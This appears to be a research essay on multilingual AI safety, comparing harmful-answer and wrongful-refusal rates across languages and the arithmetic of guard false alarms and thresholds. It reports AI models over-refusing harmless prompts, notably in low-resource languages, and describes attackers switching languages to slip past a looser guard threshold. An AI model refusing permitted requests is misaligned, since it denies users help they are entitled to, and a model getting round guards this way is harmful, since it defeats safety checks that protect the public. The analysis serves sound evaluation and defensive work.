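Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. The judge applied the refusal label to any clear refusal to engage, which could include a response saying that the model can't read Punjabi. The test also cut every answer off at 200 tokens. With a tokenizer like Qwen2.5's, 200 tokens of Odia hold about as much content as 20 tokens of English. The judge marked some unfinished answers as ambiguous, which may help explain why it gave that label to 53.8% of Qwen1.5-7B's Odia answers.

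The prompts in both tests were first written in English. LinguaSafe, a 2025 test in 12 languages including Malay and Bengali, combines translated prompts, prompts rewritten for the local culture and prompts that speakers wrote from scratch, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that all three kinds use the same categories of harm. A tester can therefore compare them within one language to see whether a gap comes from the translation.

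MORBench, a test of over-refusal in seven well-resourced languages, selects prompts that models are likely to misjudge. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes the process. A language model writes harmful prompts and rewrites each into five that sound harmful but should be harmless, and two other models remove any that are still harmful. The developers then calculate a direction v in a model's internal values much as Aziz and colleagues did, but from the average for harmful prompts to the average for harmless prompts that several models refused. Each candidate x gets the score

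score(x) = cos(h(x) − h(s), v),

where h(x) is a simplified form of the model's internal values and s is a harmful reference prompt. A high score means that x differs from the harmful prompt in the same way as the wrongly refused ones do. The final set has the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each language and each of 12 subjects, or 8,400 in all.

Gemma-3-27B refused 0.75% of these prompts in English, 3.30% in German and 6.06% in Japanese. Llama 4 Scout refused 0.75% in English and 3.38% in Japanese. The paper attributes higher refusal rates to sparser safety data, but an older model, Llama-2-7B, showed the opposite pattern, refusing 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese ones and 1% of the Italian ones. Some of these differences may come from the prompts, which are not translations of one another and were checked by models instead of native speakers.

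### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language. The prompts cover 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model through its API without extra instructions, and also with the instructions it uses on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful answers, API (%) | Harmful answers, Claude.ai (%) | Harmless prompts refused, API (%) | Harmless prompts refused, Claude.ai (%) |
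|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

The Claude.ai instructions prevented most of Fable 5.1's harmful answers but added about one refusal per 300 harmless prompts. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. It ran the tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so the refusal rates don't include the classifiers' interventions.

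These results are averages over all seven languages. An earlier card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, gives separate results for each language.

| Language | Opus 4.6: harmful answers (%) | Opus 4.6: harmless refused (%) | Haiku 4.5: harmful answers (%) | Haiku 4.5: harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
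| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.61 | 0.38 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 0.26 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.30 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.21 |

Opus 4.6 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in Arabic and Hindi as in English, but it also gave fewer harmful answers in both languages. A stricter threshold for refusal would produce this pattern. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused slightly more harmless prompts and gave slightly more harmful answers in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean and Russian than in English, which suggests that it is somewhat less able to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in those languages.

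All of these rates are low, partly because the prompts are easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the harmless prompts in this test but 8.50% in a harder one, whose prompts gave long justifications for innocent questions. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so the card has no refusal rate for such prompts in Hindi.

### How an average hides a badly served language

The wrongful refusal rate in one language could be much higher than Fable 5.1's average of 0.34% on Claude.ai. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts and all the wrongful refusals were in Hindi, the Hindi rate would be 7 × 0.34%, or about 2.4%.

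Averages over real traffic can hide even more, because they give little weight to languages with few users. Suppose 0.5% of a service's traffic is in Somali and its guard flags 2% of harmless Somali messages. Somali then adds

0.005 × 2% = 0.01 percentage points

to the overall false positive rate. If the rate in every other language is 0.05%, the operator sees an average of about 0.06% and may conclude that all is well. Yet a Somali speaker is 40 times as likely as other users to have a harmless message flagged. Out of 10 million harmless messages, the guard would wrongly flag 1,000 in Somali and 4,975 in all other languages combined. One in six false alarms would come from one message in 200.

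### Why most flags can be wrong

Service A's guard, in the example near the beginning, raised mostly false alarms with a 5% false positive rate. A guard with a far lower rate can do the same if attacks are rare enough. Let a be the share of exchanges that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

correct flags = ar / [ar + (1 − a)f].

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, and a guard has 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. In 10 million exchanges, the guard catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Only about 2% of its flags are correct.

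In the Somali example, with its 2% false positive rate, only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct. Even if attackers favored Somali and attacks were 100 times as common, at one in 1,000, more than 95% of the flags would still be wrong. A flag alone is therefore a very poor reason to suspend someone's account.

### Losses other than refusal

A service can also give speakers of a language poorer answers without refusing their requests. If it translates a Somali prompt for the main model and then translates the English answer back, an error in either direction can spoil the reply. If each translation keeps the meaning 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both translations keep the meaning in only 64% of exchanges. Using the translation only as input to a classifier avoids these errors in the reply, because the main model still receives the original prompt. But Lucas and colleagues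 point out that the classifier may then lack the cultural context it needs to judge harm.

Users can also get poorer service when a system falls back to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks run by Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company. Most of these were science questions. The effect may be worse in languages that weaker models handle badly. In Akinode and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected slightly fewer harmless English prompts than Opus 4.8 (12% against 16%) but many more in the African languages (39% against 28%). A service that fell back from Opus to Haiku could look fine in English while giving Yoruba speakers many more useless answers.

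An operator that can't check a language might block it. Speakers of that language would then face a 100% false positive rate, but if the language made up 0.1% of traffic, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues note that developers do not routinely list the languages their models support, so people may not know about such a block in advance. The researchers also warn that wrongful refusals can push people to write in another language or move to services with fewer rules.

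Users can challenge a decision only if they know about it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic at first did not tell users when Fable 5's safeguards limited its help with building advanced language models. It then made flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and revised its system card to match. To challenge a decision, a Somali speaker also needs a notice she can read, a way to reply in Somali and a reviewer who understands the conversation.

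### Separating the effect of a defense from weak language ability

If a service answers fewer harmless prompts helpfully in Somali than in English, the cause may be a defense, the model's poor Somali, or both. A tester can separate the two causes by running the same prompts with the defense on and off.

| Helpful answers to harmless prompts | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Defense off | 96% | 70% |
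| Defense on | 95% | 62% |

With the defense on, the gap between English and Somali is 33 percentage points. The model accounts for 26 of these, since they are present without the defense. The defense adds the other 7 by lowering performance by 1 point in English and 8 in Somali. Better calibration might remove those 7 points, but closing the rest of the gap requires a model with better Somali.

A tester can easily switch off a guard model, a translator or a language block, but measuring the effect of safety training requires a version of the model from before that training, because the training changes the model itself. Lucas and colleagues cite such a comparison for harmful answers. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77.4% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Afterward, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. Training reduced harmful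 answers much less in low-resource languages, which produced most of the gap between the two groups.

The deflections in TukaBench probably come mainly from weak language ability. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into harmful prompts in African languages, the models deflected less often, which suggests that the English words helped them understand the request. Any loss caused by a guard or a fallback would add to this weakness.

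### Do speakers of low-resource languages get more harm and less help?

Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages suffer a "dual curse" in which models give them both more harmful content and less useful help. Their main evidence is a 2024 study of GPT-4 by Shen and colleagues. Harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, while the share of instructions the model followed fell from nearly 100% to about 80%.

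The second figure measures language ability, so it does not show that safety systems refuse more legitimate requests in these languages. GPT-4 is also an old model, and Lucas and colleagues call for others to repeat the measurements. They had little other evidence to draw on, as only 18 of the 207 safety studies they reviewed properly evaluated low-resource languages.

TukaBench offers a test with newer models. The table compares English with the average of the same six African languages as before.

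| Model | Harmful answers to harmful prompts, English → African languages (%) | Helpful answers to harmless prompts, English → African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 → 23.5 | 42 → 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 16 → 24 |
| Grok-3 | 32.8 → 31.5 | 51 → 37 |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 | 41 → 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 47 → 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 38 → 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1 → 21.9 | 41 → 30 |
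| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4 → 18.5 | 41 → 28 |

Four of the eight models fit the argument: GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-3.2. GPT-5.2 gave more harmful answers but was also more helpful. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were less helpful but not more harmful, and Grok-4.3 was less harmful and no less helpful. Across all 16 models that Akinode and colleagues tested on harmful prompts, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, a much smaller increase than the jump from 1% to 35%.

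The judge's errors could be hiding a larger increase. Native speakers labeled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful in a sample of 50 prompts per language, while the judge, GPT-4.1, labeled 9.3% as harmful on the full set. Without the same check in English, it is unclear how much of this difference is specific to African languages. The evidence for less help is therefore stronger than the evidence for more harm. Whether harm increases depends on the model, and this finding is least certain where automatic judges are least reliable.

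Lucas and colleagues also offer an explanation based on reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer and are commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They report that reward models are right 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% to 50% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. Safety training that relies on these predictions therefore gets no useful signal in those languages. They conclude that developers must build safety in during pretraining, because later training can't make up for what the model never learned.

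The first part of this explanation is plausible, but their own experiment weakens the conclusion, because later training closed most of the gap between dialects and standard American English. They tested 20 guards on 50 dialects of English. Accuracy averaged 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples shrank the gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, although the guards still missed harmful content about 6 points more often in six of the dialects. They also describe the Aya model's method as safety training during pretraining, although Aya's developers used it in fine-tuning.

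### Choosing a remedy

An operator can set a separate threshold for each language so that the guard flags the same share of harmless prompts in every language. This works if the guard's scores in a language are merely shifted up or down. If the guard is also worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts in that language, a new threshold only trades one kind of error for another.

To see the difference, suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on μ_N for harmless prompts and μ_H for harmful ones. With threshold t,

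false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − μ_N) and recall = 1 − Φ(t − μ_H),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In English, let μ_N = 0, μ_H = 4.94 and t = 3.29. In both other languages, harmless prompts score 1.24 higher than in English. Harmful prompts have shifted by the same amount in language A, but in language B they score only 3 points above harmless ones.

| Language | False positives, English threshold | Recall, English threshold | False positives, own threshold | Recall, own threshold |
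|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05% | 95% | 0.05% | 95% |
| A (scores shifted) | 2% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 95% |
| B (scores shifted, poorer separation) | 2% | 83% | 0.05% | 39% |

A separate threshold solves the problem in A, but in B it spares harmless users while letting through more than half of the attacks. Aziz and colleagues found that in most low-resource languages, harm scores shift but still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that many of these languages resemble A, at least for checks on a model's internal values. Setting a threshold this strict also takes thousands of harmless prompts in each language, because an operator would expect only three false alarms in 6,000.

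Language B needs a better classifier, and one way to train it is directly on the boundary between harmful and benign requests, using matched benign pairs. The results vary. Training on MSafeTemp cut over-refusal in the Apertus models but raised it in Olmo. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* reports much smaller effects from training on 2,400 prompts selected the same way as MORBench's. With direct preference optimization, Qwen2.5's refusal rate on MORBench fell from 25.4% to 23.9%, and Llama 2's from 32.6% to 31.8%.

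Review by native speakers costs less than people often assume, at least for testing. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 for each prompt that a speaker translated or corrected and $0.20 for each answer that a speaker labeled. At those rates, preparing 300 harmless prompts and having three people label each answer would cost 300 × ($0.50 + 3 × $0.20), or $330 per language. A test of 6,000 prompts would cost $6,600. Reviewers can also identify the subjects on which a guard makes mistakes most often. But they are too slow to help someone who needs an answer immediately, since a successful appeal the next day would be of little use.

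Falling back to a weaker model helps immediately, and it suits languages in which the guard is unreliable but the weaker model still writes well. If the weaker model can barely write the language, the fallback is little better than a refusal. Operators should test the weaker model in a language before using it there, and should tell users when it is answering.

### Why a looser threshold may draw attackers

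Setting a separate guard threshold for each language creates a security problem, because attackers can choose which language to use. Anyone with a free translation tool can send a request in another language, and after a few tries they may find that the guard is less strict in that language.

Suppose 100 attacks arrive, one in B and the rest in English. With B's own threshold, the guard misses 0.05 × 99 + 0.61 × 1, or about 6, hardly more than before the change. But if attackers switch until half of the attacks are in B, it misses 33. With the old, stricter threshold, it would have missed 11 of the same attacks. A test on last month's attacks would not predict this increase, because the attackers switch to B in response to the new threshold.

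The operator can avoid the choice by keeping both thresholds. It blocks prompts that score above the higher one and sends those between the two to a stronger classifier. In B, that middle band holds about 2% of harmless prompts and 44% of attacks. If B makes up 0.5% of traffic, the second check examines only about one in 10,000 exchanges across the whole service, so even a slow, expensive model would add little to the total cost. A strict check on the answer also helps when the attacker asks for the reply in English, the language in which the classifier works best. If the attacker accepts a reply in B, the protection depends on how well the second classifier works in B.
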